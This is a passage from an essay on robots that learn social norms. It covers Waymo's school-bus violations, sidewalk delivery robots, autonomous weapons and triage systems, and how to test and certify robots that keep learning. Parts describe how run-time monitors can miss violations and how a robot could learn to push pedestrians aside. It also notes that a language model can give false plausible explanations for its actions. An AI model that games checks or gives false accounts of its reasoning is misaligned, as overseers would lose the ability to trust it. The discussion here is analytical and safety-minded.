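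One of the January violations had a different cause. On 12 January, according to a preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. (The NTSB is the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.) The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Many researchers suggest that a robot in doubt should ask a person, but here the person gave the wrong answer.

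Five of the six vehicles that passed that bus had human drivers. A program trained on that morning's traffic in that street would have learned to pass the bus.

Waymo says that its cars do better than human drivers around school buses. Austin's school district used to record 10,000 to 12,000 illegal passes of its buses a year by all drivers, and still records a little over 7,000 since it fitted cameras. Testing Waymo's claim would also require knowing how often its cars and human drivers each met a stopped bus. NPR also reports Waymo's claim of 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and two independent analyses that support its claim to be safer than human drivers. But Waymo is comparing its cars with human drivers, while the district is judging them by the law, which a car can break even if it drives better than the average person.

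The dispute was still open in November 2026. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA began a new inquiry into 2,895 cars on 9 November because most of the incidents had happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, though schools were closed for part of that time. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company announced two more recalls on 20 November. The first was for cars that drive into closed motorway lanes. The second concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a car was obeying an officer when something briefly blocked its view of him.

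Errors can spread faster through a fleet of this kind than among human drivers. One software release put the fault in about 3,000 cars within weeks, while a bad habit picked up by a human driver stays mostly with that driver. A correction that works can spread just as fast as the fault did.

### Who steps aside for a delivery robot

Delivery robots use the pavement but are not pedestrians. Their operators say the robots identify and avoid objects, cross streets safely and react to their surroundings, according to MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'*. None of these abilities amounts to learning norms from the people the robots meet, and the accounts of the disputes contain no indication that a pedestrian's objection changes what a robot does next time.

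A Chicago resident out walking with his family found that they had to dodge the robots, rather than the other way round. His petition to suspend the robots until the city has tested their safety and set clear rules had about 4,400 signatures when MyJoyOnline reported on it. He says that people often have to step into the street, and that robots have struck pedestrians and blocked emergency vehicles. These are a campaigner's reports, but officials have seen some of the same problems. Ardy Kassakhian, the mayor of Glendale, California, saw a "stand-off" between a robot and an elderly person, and broken-down robots in the way.

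Cities have reacted differently:

- Toronto has banned the robots from its pavements since 2021, and San Francisco limits them to less busy areas.
- Chicago licensed Coco Robotics in November 2024, and Serve Robotics started there in September 2025. The trial ends in May 2027 unless the city council acts, according to CBS News' *Chicago Ald. Daniel La Spata seeks feedback about rolling delivery robots*.
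- In Chicago's 1st Ward, nearly 83% of about 500 people who answered a survey strongly opposed letting the robots into more of the area. The alderman blocked the expansion but let Coco keep its existing zone, as Futurism's *Large Area of Chicago Bans Delivery Robots After Resident Outcry* reports. People chose whether to answer, so annoyed residents probably had more than their share of replies.
- Glendale considered a moratorium, but in July 2026 its council opted for a regulated trial instead, according to Butcher, in *Council Votes to Implement PDD Pilot Program*.

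Serve told Glendale that it had made 20,000 deliveries there since January 2025, which it counts as 20,000 fewer car trips. That assumes every customer's food would otherwise have come by car. In Chicago it called the robots "an option for the consumer" and not a mandate. But only the customer gets to choose, and other people still meet the robots on their way. Vandals have damaged Starship Technologies' robots in Sheffield. The company says that its machines are perfectly safe and that perceptions need to change.

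The hostility isn't universal. Coco runs 50 to 100 robots in Santa Monica, and in Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* the official in charge of the city's programme says complaints are rare, though occasionally someone complains that a robot has treated them "brusquely". Few complaints don't necessarily mean few conflicts, since most people who step around a robot won't report it.

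### Good scores and annoyed neighbours

*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) lists eight goals for a robot moving among people. Three of these are safety, comfort and politeness. Legibility means that people can tell what the robot is about to do. Social competency means keeping to social norms, and agent understanding means predicting what others will do. Proactivity means taking the initiative, for instance by backing out of a deadlock. Contextual appropriateness means behaving differently in a hospital corridor than in an empty car park.

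Testers can measure some of this by counting collisions, timing the journey, and recording how close the robot came to people and for how long. For other qualities, they need people who have met the robot or watched it to rate how polite or predictable it seemed.

A robot can seem to keep a good distance from pedestrians when they are the ones making room. It might cover 200 metres of pavement in three minutes without hitting anyone, and stay at least a metre from everyone only because 12 people stepped out of its way. Testers would therefore also have to measure the pedestrians' detours, by comparing their paths with and without the robot. A robot that learned from recordings of its own successful journeys could even learn to drive straight on, since people had moved aside when it did so before.

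Ratings have a different weakness, because someone who meets one robot for a minute in a study may find it charming, as the Chicago petitioner did at first. He changed his mind on a later walk, when he had to give way to one and began to imagine dozens of them. Participants also rate only how the robot passed them, so their ratings don't show whether they think it should have been there at all. Robots could leave people more room and still not resolve Kassakhian's complaint that nobody had asked the city's permission to use its pavements for business.

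### Pedestrians whom the recordings leave out

Next City reports that critics say delivery robots get in the way of wheelchair users in particular. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, described crossing a busy street towards a dropped kerb where a Starship robot was standing. She couldn't get off the road until she found a way past it. The university suspended the trial for a time. A pedestrian waiting to cross would also stand at the kerb. People on foot can step up onto the kerb beside the robot, so nearly everyone in a recording of that corner would have passed without trouble.

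Recordings contain few examples to correct this. The 60 scenes in SocialNav-SUB include about 400 people, all on a university campus. If one in 200 used a wheelchair (an invented share), there would be two wheelchair users, and a model could misjudge both with almost no effect on its average score. The same applies to someone with a white cane, who may not notice a silent machine, or a deaf person who doesn't hear it beep. A robot trained by cloning also copies the most common response to a walker in its way, which is to slow down and let him step aside.

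More recordings would help only if they included many more disabled people, and even then an average penalty for closeness would mostly reflect people who aren't disabled. It seems better to write these norms down as fixed rules, such as never stopping on a dropped kerb, always leaving enough width for a wheelchair, and backing away when someone can't get past. Disabled people should help write the rules and try the robot on real pavements, and testers should report those results separately from the average.

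Some companies also offer disabled pedestrians something in return. Coco's robots now report obstacles such as badly parked scooters to BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind and partially sighted people. The service began in Helsinki and runs in four American cities, including Chicago. It could keep a blind person from walking into a scooter, but it would be more useful if the app also warned users about the robots.

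## Armed forces: weapons, triage and what may be learned

Armed forces write down more of their norms than cities or families do. The laws of war apply to every soldier, and commanders add rules of engagement before an operation, which state when and against whom troops may use force. Soldiers also have unwritten norms, such as how roughly they treat civilians at a checkpoint and whether they report a comrade who breaks the rules. A robot that learned from the people around it would pick up those habits along with the written rules.

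Robots could work for an army as weapons, as medical assistants that help sort casualties, or as support machines that carry supplies and clear obstacles. A supply robot might at worst give away a unit's position, but a weapon could kill a family. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. The person who activated it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. A drone whose pilot chooses every target isn't autonomous in this sense, and an autonomous weapon doesn't have to use AI.

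### Checks before a robot fires

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, developed the best-known proposal for keeping such a weapon within the law. His paper with Ulam and Duncan, *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, describes a program that sits between a robot's planning software and its weapons. People first turn the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement into a set of constraints. These include prohibitions, such as a ban on attacking hospitals, and obligations, such as an order to stop enemy vehicles on a certain road.

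Suppose an armed aircraft detects a column of trucks on that road. In Arkin's design, an attack has to pass four checks.

1. The evidence that the trucks belong to the enemy must be strong enough.
2. The attack must not break any prohibition. If the trucks have stopped beside a hospital, the governor blocks it.
3. An obligation must call for the attack. If none does, the aircraft holds its fire even though nothing forbids the attack.
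4. The expected harm to civilians must not be out of proportion to the target's military value. The program compares weapons and firing positions to find the combination that does the least harm.

An attack ρ can go ahead only if it belongs to P_l-ethical, the set of lethal responses that the constraints permit. The governor replaces any other attack with the null response, so the robot does nothing. It then notifies the planning software, which can look for another way to carry out the mission, and tells the operator which constraint the attack might have broken.

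The governor follows written norms and doesn't learn any. That makes it fairly easy to verify, because an engineer can search for inputs that would let a forbidden attack through. But its decisions depend on the robot's description of the scene. If the sensors misidentify farm workers as soldiers, an attack that would kill them may pass all four checks.

An operator can override the governor, but the system would then send a message to military lawyers. Arkin told Hyman that he hoped this would discourage illegal attacks, and that he didn't know whether the Department of Defense would use the design. He has since adapted it for a robot that helps a patient and a caregiver manage their relationship, according to his interview with Weng.

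### Learning that can only restrict

Arkin added a second program, the ethical adaptor, which responds after an attack has done more harm than the robot predicted. Arkin based it on a mathematical model of guilt by the psychologists Smits and De Boeck. In the robot, guilt is only a number, V, which rises when a strike harms civilians unexpectedly. Once V passes a threshold, the robot can no longer use its weapons. Suppose the threshold is 1 (the numbers are invented). A strike that the robot predicted would harm nobody injures a bystander, and V rises to 0.6. A second such strike raises V to 1.2, which disables the weapons.

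In the 2009 design, the adaptor may only tighten the limits on lethal force. V can't fall during a mission, even if later strikes go well, and only people can lift the restrictions afterwards. Arkin applies the same principle to the constraints themselves, so a robot may add prohibitions but not remove them.

This asymmetry would make a learning weapon much easier to check. Suppose inspectors have found that the original constraints never permit an attack on a marked hospital. Each new prohibition can only remove attacks from the permitted set, so the finding still holds after a year of learning. If the robot could also relax its constraints, the inspectors would have to check them again after every change. The guarantee holds only if the robot learns no new obligations, because an obligation can call for an attack, and doesn't get worse at recognising hospitals.

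A one-way rule also limits the damage from bad teachers, since the worst they can do is make the robot too cautious. People could still die as a result, because a weapon that does not fire may fail to protect a convoy of refugees. An enemy could also stage civilian casualties to raise V until the robot stopped firing.

### Machines, soldiers and the laws of war

Arkin thinks such machines could break the laws of war less often than soldiers do. A robot doesn't need to shoot first to save itself, so it can wait to see whether a man at a checkpoint is reaching for a gun or for his papers. It also doesn't panic or seek revenge. Arkin cites a 2006 US military survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About one in ten reported mistreating non-combatants. Routledge, which published his 2009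 book, says the book is about robots that could "potentially" behave more ethically than people on the battlefield.

The survey gives good reason not to trust soldiers' self-control, and also reason not to let a robot learn from them. If a unit jokes about beating prisoners, the jokes are a social reward for the beatings. If the unit is silent about the beatings, a robot could also learn that nobody objects.

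The computer scientist Noel Sharkey doubts that a machine could obey the law's principle of distinction, which requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants. The law defines a civilian largely as anyone who isn't a combatant, and a programmer can't turn that into a test a machine could apply to camera images. Soldiers supplement the definition with common sense about why someone is carrying a rifle. A shepherd may carry one against wolves, and a fighter who is trying to surrender may still be holding one. This objection is the most vulnerable to technical progress, because machines have become much better at describing scenes. However, fighters often try to look like civilians, and recognising them is harder than recognising an object that isn't disguised.

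The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that people have a duty not to delegate the decision to kill, even to a machine that never makes mistakes, because a person has to consider the reasons for taking a life and a machine can't. On this view, killing with an autonomous weapon violates the victim's dignity even if he was a lawful target. One could reply that an artillery crew firing at a map reference doesn't consider its victims individually either, but somebody did decide to shell that place at that time. An autonomous weapon may select its target hours after anyone last thought about the attack.

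The International Committee of the Red Cross is concerned that people can't reliably predict and limit the effects of these weapons. Anews also reports that the UN human rights office doubts that machines can make the complex assessments the law requires and asks who would be accountable. Arkin answers in a paper for the UN that commanders would give a robot its mission, as they do with a soldier, so a human remains in control at the highest level. This answer works better for a governor with fixed constraints than for a weapon that learns. If a weapon had spent a year learning from forty soldiers, it would be hard to say who had chosen the rule that led it to fire.

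Nobody has tested Arkin's claim in combat, and a test would raise the same dispute as Waymo's cars in Austin, because a machine could do better than the average soldier and still commit acts for which a soldier would go to prison. His argument seems strongest where there are few civilians and targets are easy to recognise, as when missiles are flying towards a warship, and weakest in towns.

### Why examples teach little about proportionality

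The laws of war also forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Sharkey says the easy problem of proportionality is choosing the weapon that will harm the fewest civilians, and the hard problem is deciding whether the advantage justifies any civilian deaths at all. The governor's fourth check deals with the easy problem. People must supply the target's military value before the governor can compare it with the expected harm to civilians.

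Developers might try to teach a program to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage by training it on commanders' past decisions. Suppose destroying a bridge would probably kill two civilians. The commander approves the strike on Monday, when an enemy brigade is about to cross, but refuses on Wednesday, after the brigade has crossed. The aircraft's cameras show the same bridge and the same people on both days. The military plan has changed, so the program can't learn why her decisions differed unless somebody describes the plan to it.

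A strike's results are also misleading, because its legality depends on what the commander could reasonably expect. A reckless strike may kill nobody because a wedding party left early, and a lawful one may kill a family hiding in a cellar that no one knew about. Reinforcement learning based on those results would reward the reckless strike and punish the lawful one.

Records of past strikes are also a poor sample. Armies keep most of them secret, courts have ruled on very few strikes, and a strike that a commander considered and rejected may leave little trace. A program using inverse reinforcement learning could estimate from the available records how many civilian deaths commanders had accepted for a given target, much as it could estimate how many seconds a pedestrian will give up to avoid brushing past somebody. That figure would be a descriptive norm, so it wouldn't show whether the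 deaths had been excessive.

### Blame for a missile strike

Robots could also learn from people's reactions, but people may judge a machine and a person differently for the same act. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2019) reports three surveys that tested this using a planned missile strike on a terrorist compound. The strike would endanger a child, but cancelling it would risk a terrorist attack. The decision fell to a human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone, depending on the version.

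Among the participants, 72% were comfortable making moral judgments about the AI and 51% about the drone. More than 80% of these people said that the missile launch was the right choice, whether the pilot, the AI or the drone had to decide. But they blamed the pilot more for cancelling than for launching, while the choice made less difference to how much they blamed the machines. Malle and his co-authors suggest that people see the pilot more readily than a machine as part of a chain of command, which helps to justify launching.

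A robot that learned from blame could therefore learn a different norm from a pilot, even though people say the same norm applies to both. The results also exclude everyone who wouldn't judge a machine morally, about half the sample in the drone's case.

### Triage when the experts disagree

When medics have more casualties than they can treat at once, they do triage, which means deciding whom to treat first. In 2022 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme called In the Moment for decisions like these, where trusted experts disagree and there is no agreed right answer to score a decision against.

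DARPA planned to give the same scenarios to human medics, an ordinary algorithm and an algorithm aligned with a particular expert. Other triage professionals would read the decisions without knowing which came from a person, then say which decision-maker they would delegate to. Because the measure is willingness to delegate, two professionals with opposite views could each choose an algorithm that decides as they would. Their willingness would be evidence of trust, but it wouldn't show that more patients would survive.

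To align an algorithm with an expert, researchers first need a description of how that expert decides. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), a paper from the programme, breaks decision-making down into six attributes, which the researchers took from earlier studies and interviews with triage experts: following protocol, fairness, risk aversion, continuing to care for a current patient, usefulness to the greatest number, and moral desert (whether some casualties deserve treatment more than others). Each test scenario offers choices that show a high or low level of an attribute. The researchers tell a language model which level to aim for and count how often it picks the matching choice.

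Suppose the model is tested on ten scenarios about risk (the numbers are invented). When told to be cautious, it picks the cautious answer in nine. When told to accept risk, it picks the risky answer in six, so its overall score is 15 out of 20, or 75%. A model that ignored the instructions and was always cautious would score 50%, but it would score 100% if the test included only the instruction to be cautious.

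The researchers found that instructions alone could steer open models such as Llama 2 towards an attribute. *ALIGN* (2025) turned this into software that lets a user pick an attribute and compare the aligned model with an unaligned one. *DecisionFlow* (2025) applied a newer method to 12 targets, the high and low ends of all six attributes. These results come from written multiple-choice questions, mostly about one attribute at a time, whereas a medic has to weigh several attributes at once with incomplete information about the patients.

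They also assume that an expert's preferences are stable enough to copy. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) questions this, citing decades of research in which even experts didn't have consistent preferences. An algorithm aligned with a surgeon's preferences might therefore disagree with her a few days later.

Some of the settings also cover decisions that the law does not leave to experts. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment, so a medic may not treat her own side's sprained ankle before an enemy's severed artery. A system set to low fairness or high moral desert might treat the ankle first. Researchers need such settings to test whether a model responds to instructions, but a field system should fix the medical rule and let medics adjust only what the rule leaves open,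 such as how much risk to accept in moving a patient.

In these papers, someone selects the values and the model applies them, rather than learning norms from a medical unit. Other triage systems handle an earlier step, assessing how badly each person is hurt. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025) describes one that its developers tested in the field evaluations of the DARPA Triage Challenge. They intend it only to support human responders, who would keep the final judgment.

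### Robots that carry and clear

A robot that brings ammunition and water to a platoon resembles a hospital delivery robot more than a missile. It must keep out of people's line of fire, make way for stretchers, and stay quiet and unlit at night. Units probably do some of these things differently, and a robot that moves from an American unit to a Polish one may have to learn new hand signals. Soldiers could teach it such norms during exercises, where most mistakes would be harmless.

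A platoon also has clearer lines of authority than a hospital ward or a family, so a robot would have less trouble deciding whose corrections to follow. It should still keep some norms that no sergeant can train away, such as not driving over a wounded person to save time.

In guidance of October 2026, Acting Army Secretary Adam Telle asked for several such machines by fiscal year 2028, including resupply boats, systems for breaching obstacles and vehicles that operate alongside crewed ones. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists them with autonomous artillery and combat vehicles. Nothing in the article suggests that these support machines will learn norms from soldiers. If the army later arms a supply robot, it should treat everything the robot has learned from its platoon as untested.

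### When a weapon's software changes

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It doesn't ban them, but it requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Most autonomous ones also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms, so it doesn't apply to triage and supply robots.

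An approved weapon needs a new senior review if changes in its algorithms, missions, targets, operating locations or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the scope of the earlier approval. After the first operational tests, engineers have to check that each further change, even a small one, hasn't weakened critical safety features. Testers may also have to examine how the weapon behaves in any new operating state, and retest the whole system if a change affects how the weapon moves between states.

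This works for a software release, which has a date and a list of changes. But suppose a weapon slightly adjusted its criteria for identifying hostile vehicles after each of 200 patrols. No single adjustment would be substantial, but by the end it might attack vehicles that the reviewers would never have approved as targets. The directive has no separate rule for learning in the field and doesn't define how large a substantial difference is. It does require monitoring for changes in the weapon's environment, data and use, which might reveal the drift. It would be safer to let the weapon collect data but change its software only at set intervals, so that testers could examine each version.

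Weapons that only engage targets an operator has selected don't need the senior review, nor do supervised systems that defend bases or ships against objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it couldn't comment on the review of any particular weapon, so outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are.

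The directive dates from 2012. The 2023 revision left its core unchanged, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered another update within 90 days and a review every year after that, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). The deadline passed in early September, and by December the Pentagon didn't seem to have published a new version.

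Congress may add its own requirements. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a committee draft from June that would write the review process into law. The draft would also require weapons to keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and set up a register of failures and near misses. The records and the register would help investigators find out what a learning weapon had learned.

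Military doctrine is moving towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on targeting guidance, approved in April 2026, that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself.

### Two more years in Geneva

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although the existing laws of war apply to them. States have discussed the subject for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one country can block a proposal.

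The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. As a compromise, a group of government experts now has two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying a binding agreement is still possible.

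The Red Cross regretted the result and pointed out that a month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states had called for negotiations. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former officers want states to prepare for talks outside the convention. These talks wouldn't need Russia's consent, but a treaty wouldn't bind the main military powers if they refused to sign it.

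The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly or have unpredictable effects, and to restrict the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons could rule out many forms of learning in the field, because even the engineers who built a weapon might not know what it would do after a month of use. A weapon whose learning could only make it more restrictive, like Arkin's, might still be acceptable.

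### Testing for a war nobody can rehearse

DARPA has a second programme, ASIMOV (unrelated to Google DeepMind's benchmark), on how to test autonomous weapons against ethical norms. It issued the call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), in January 2024, and announced seven contracts that December, each for a different approach (DARPA, 2024). The programme aims to measure both how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready a system is to act in it. If every test involves a lone tank in a desert, making the right decision in 99% of them is weak evidence that a weapon would do so in much harder situations, such as when the same tank is in a market at dusk with an ambulance behind it.

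DARPA's *ASIMOV* web page still described the same aims in October 2025. DARPA doesn't seem to have published a finished benchmark or scores for any weapon by December 2026, so the approach remains unproven.

Even with a good set of scenarios, testers would have to decide how many tests are enough. Suppose a weapon has a probability p of making an unlawful attack in each engagement, and the engagements are independent. The chance that it completes n tests without an unlawful attack is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 1,000, this chance falls to 5% after about 3,000 tests, so testers need about 3,000 tests without an unlawful attack to be 95% confident that p is below 1 in 1,000. The tests must also resemble the war in which the army will use the weapon. If the weapon then learns something that could change its decisions, the earlier results become weaker evidence of how it will behave.

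Real battles provide little suitable data, because each war has its own terrain, uniforms and tactics, and survivors disagree about what happened. Exercises are a poor substitute, because the civilians are actors who know where to stand, nobody is afraid of dying, and no families are hiding in buildings about to come under fire.

The enemy will also change its behaviour in response to the weapon. If fighters notice that it never attacks vehicles with a red cross on them, some may paint one on their trucks, which is a crime. A weapon that learned from this could start attacking real ambulances, which is also a crime. A prohibition that learning can't weaken would protect the real ambulances, though it would let some of the false ones through.

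Directive 3000.09 calls for tests against adversaries who adapt. The Senate committee's draft assigns these tests to the Pentagon's office of operational testing. The Pentagon's budget request proposed a two-thirds cut to that office, according to the Arms Control Association. In October 2026 Congress's auditors reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on six of them had identified risks in operational use, and three officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

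Under a new plan, the Pentagon would use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which autonomous systems to buy in large numbers, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat is more realistic than exercises, but units under fire can count the targets they destroy far more easily than the civilians they kill by mistake. Selecting or training weapons on counts of destroyed targets would do little to make them hold fire.

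## Testing and approving a robot that keeps learning

Suppose a hospital tests a delivery robot in March and approves it. By September, nurses and patients have corrected the robot 400 times, and it now enters rooms, waits and speaks differently. The robot is still approved, but on the basis of tests done before its behavior changed.

Regulators usually set essential requirements, and engineers then verify the system against them. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, by Fisher, Collins and colleagues, calls this process certification. A robot that learns norms is harder to certify because its specification changes along with its behaviour.

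### How many clean trials are enough

The calculation for weapons tests also works for a ward robot that breaks a norm with probability p each time it enters a room. Testers look for the highest p that would still produce n clean entries 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, testers can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. If the robot breaks the norm once, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and testers need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim.

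Not every norm needs that much evidence. Ward staff can put up with a robot that fails to knock once in 100 visits, but probably not with one that reads out a drug's name to a visitor that often. Rejecting a bad robot also takes far fewer trials than approving a good one. The models in NormAct, which followed the norm in about a quarter of trials, would have less than one chance in a million of passing ten trials without a violation.

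A robot that enters 40 rooms a day needs 750 days to make 30,000 entries. If it adopts newly learned norms once a month, it makes only about 1,200 entries between changes, enough to show a rate below 1 in 400. The maker could reach 30,000 in a month by pooling the records of 25 identical robots. But the robots are no longer identical once each has learned from its own ward, and a good average could hide one robot that has learned badly.

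The trials also have to match the conditions in which the robot will work. If one entry in 5,000 happens during an emergency, a run of 30,000 entries will include about six of these. If the robot behaves well in all six, testers can conclude only that it misbehaves in fewer than 39% of emergencies. The rule of three is too rough for so few trials, so this figure comes from the full formula. Testers therefore have to stage emergencies and count them separately. They also can't assume that results from a maternity ward hold on an oncology ward, where people demand different things.

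Testers also have to detect the violations. A bump sensor can count collisions, but a person has to judge whether the robot interrupted a conversation. If observers miss half of the violations, they need twice as many trials with no observed violations to support the same claim. A simulator can run 30,000 trials overnight, but its patients behave as its designers imagined, so the violation rate may differ with real patients.

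### Four ways to keep the evidence valid

After each update, testing has to start counting again from zero unless someone can show which of the robot's behaviors stayed the same. That is difficult with a neural network, because adjusting its weights to correct how the robot behaves at one door may change how it behaves at others.

The simplest remedy is to train the robot offline and freeze the result. The robot collects corrections, the developer trains a new version away from the ward, and testers examine that version before anyone installs it. Every robot then runs a numbered version with its own test results. But a nurse who corrects the robot on Monday will see the same mistake on Tuesday, and perhaps for the next three months, so she may stop correcting it. A frozen version can also still be faulty, as when an ordinary software release introduced Waymo's school-bus fault.

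The robot could instead keep learning, but only within fixed limits. It might learn how loudly to speak, between 45 and 60 decibels, and how long to wait after knocking, between two and ten seconds. Testers can try the extremes before approval, and anything the nurses teach later will lie in between. This assumes that the robot behaves no worse in the middle of a range than at its ends, which seems a safe assumption for volume. But each added setting doubles the number of combinations of extremes, so ten settings have 1,024. Arkin's adaptor also learns within limits, since it can only tighten a weapon's restrictions.

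A run-time monitor is a separate program that checks each action the robot proposes and blocks those that break a rule. The monitor doesn't learn, so engineers can verify it once, however much the rest of the robot changes. It also seems to make the arithmetic much easier:

P(violation) = P(robot proposes one) × P(monitor misses it)

If the robot proposes a violation in fewer than 1 in 100 entries, and the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 100 of these violations, the overall rate is below 1 in 10,000. Testers could support each estimate with 300 trials without a failure instead of running 30,000, though they would be somewhat less confident in the combined rate because either estimate could be wrong. The 300 violations used to test the monitor must resemble those the robot would really propose. If both programs rely on the same camera, a patient lying in the dark may be invisible to both, and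 the monitor will then miss nearly every violation that matters. Learning also changes which mistakes the robot makes, so the monitor's test results can go out of date even if the monitor has not changed.

A monitor also needs a safe alternative to the action it blocks. Stopping is often safe, but not on a dropped kerb or in the path of a stretcher. Monitors are better at preventing actions than at making a robot act when it should. A monitor can keep the robot out of a room, but it won't make the robot fetch a nurse unless the monitor's rules include that duty and a deadline.

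With an explicit norm base, an inspector can read what has changed. Suppose the list of changes shows that the force of "announce yourself" in patients' rooms at night has dropped from 0.8 to 0.3. The inspector can ask who taught the robot that, rerun the night deliveries and keep the existing results for the corridor. After each change, the inspector could also rerun the tools that search for conflicts among SLEEC rules. Retesting selectively saves work only if the part of the robot that recognises contexts stays frozen. If it has started to mistake the day room for a corridor, the robot will behave differently there although no norm has changed.

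A hospital could combine these approaches by freezing the robot's perception between releases, having a monitor enforce the serious prohibitions, and letting nurses adjust mild norms within limits in a norm base that somebody reads every month. If the robot's norms exist only in the weights of a large network, the hospital can use only freezing and monitoring.

### What a proof covers

Trials test a robot in a sample of the situations it may face, whereas formal verification can cover every situation in a mathematical model. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, applied formal verification to a rational agent, a program that has goals and beliefs about the world and chooses among plans by explicit rules. They gave the agent an ethical policy and proved that it picks the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs".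 In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, the same researchers had built a prototype agent for an unmanned aircraft. They verified that it behaved unethically only when none of its options was more ethical.

In an invented example, an aircraft is losing power and can land on a road or in a car park full of people. Its policy treats harm to people as worse than damage to property. The proof guarantees that if the agent believes the road is empty, it won't choose the car park. With 20 yes-or-no beliefs there are just over a million combinations, and a computer can check them all, including those that might never come up in 30,000 trials.

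But the proof will still be valid if the aircraft hits a cyclist on the road because the camera missed her. It will also be valid if the policy ranks a parked car above a cyclist, or if nobody gave the agent the option of landing in a nearby lake. Fisher, one of the researchers, described this limit in a talk, saying that verifying the agent shows "what it tries to do and why it decided to try".

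When a robot keeps learning, it matters which theorem engineers prove about it. They could prove that it follows one particular policy, but they would need a new proof whenever the policy changed. They could instead prove that it follows whatever policy it holds. That proof would stay valid however much the robot was taught, but it would also guarantee that a robot with a cruel policy acted on it.

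*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) also predicts that both proofs and tests will be difficult when a system learns new ethical principles. It describes a proof about a complete, complex robot as unrealistic, so formal methods can supply only part of the evidence. Comparing the robot's choices with an ethicist's, as the Andersons did with their panel of five, can supply another part. *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes verifying ethical properties throughout training instead of only at the end. This might catch a bad lesson sooner, but someone still has to write down the properties to check.

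### Learning combined with explicit norms

Arnold and Scheutz (2023) think that neither written rules nor training data can give a robot what they call the spirit of a norm, its unstated purpose and limits. People queue at a checkout, but someone who keeps queuing after the fire alarm sounds is oblivious to the norm's limits. A "Take One" sign beside a plate of cookies means one cookie, though someone who took the whole plate could claim to have followed its wording.

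Reinforcement learning is good at finding loopholes of this kind. A robot can learn from praise and blame that an action was right in one case and wrong in another, but not why. Adding exceptions to a written rule doesn't solve the problem either, because the list keeps growing, from fire to flood to a customer who has collapsed. Arnold and Scheutz therefore want to combine learning from data with common-sense inference from explicit norms, so that a robot can explain why it acted and what it would have done in other circumstances. In one of their examples, a visitor greets a hospital robot. The robot should respond, but stopping in a busy corridor to do so is a poor way to be polite.

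This would help testers, because a stated reason implies predictions they can check. If the robot says it kept moving because the corridor was full, they can clear the corridor and greet it again. If it still drives on, the reason it gave was false. This is a real danger with language models, which can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything. Arnold and Scheutz describe a goal for research, however, and offer no finished system to test.

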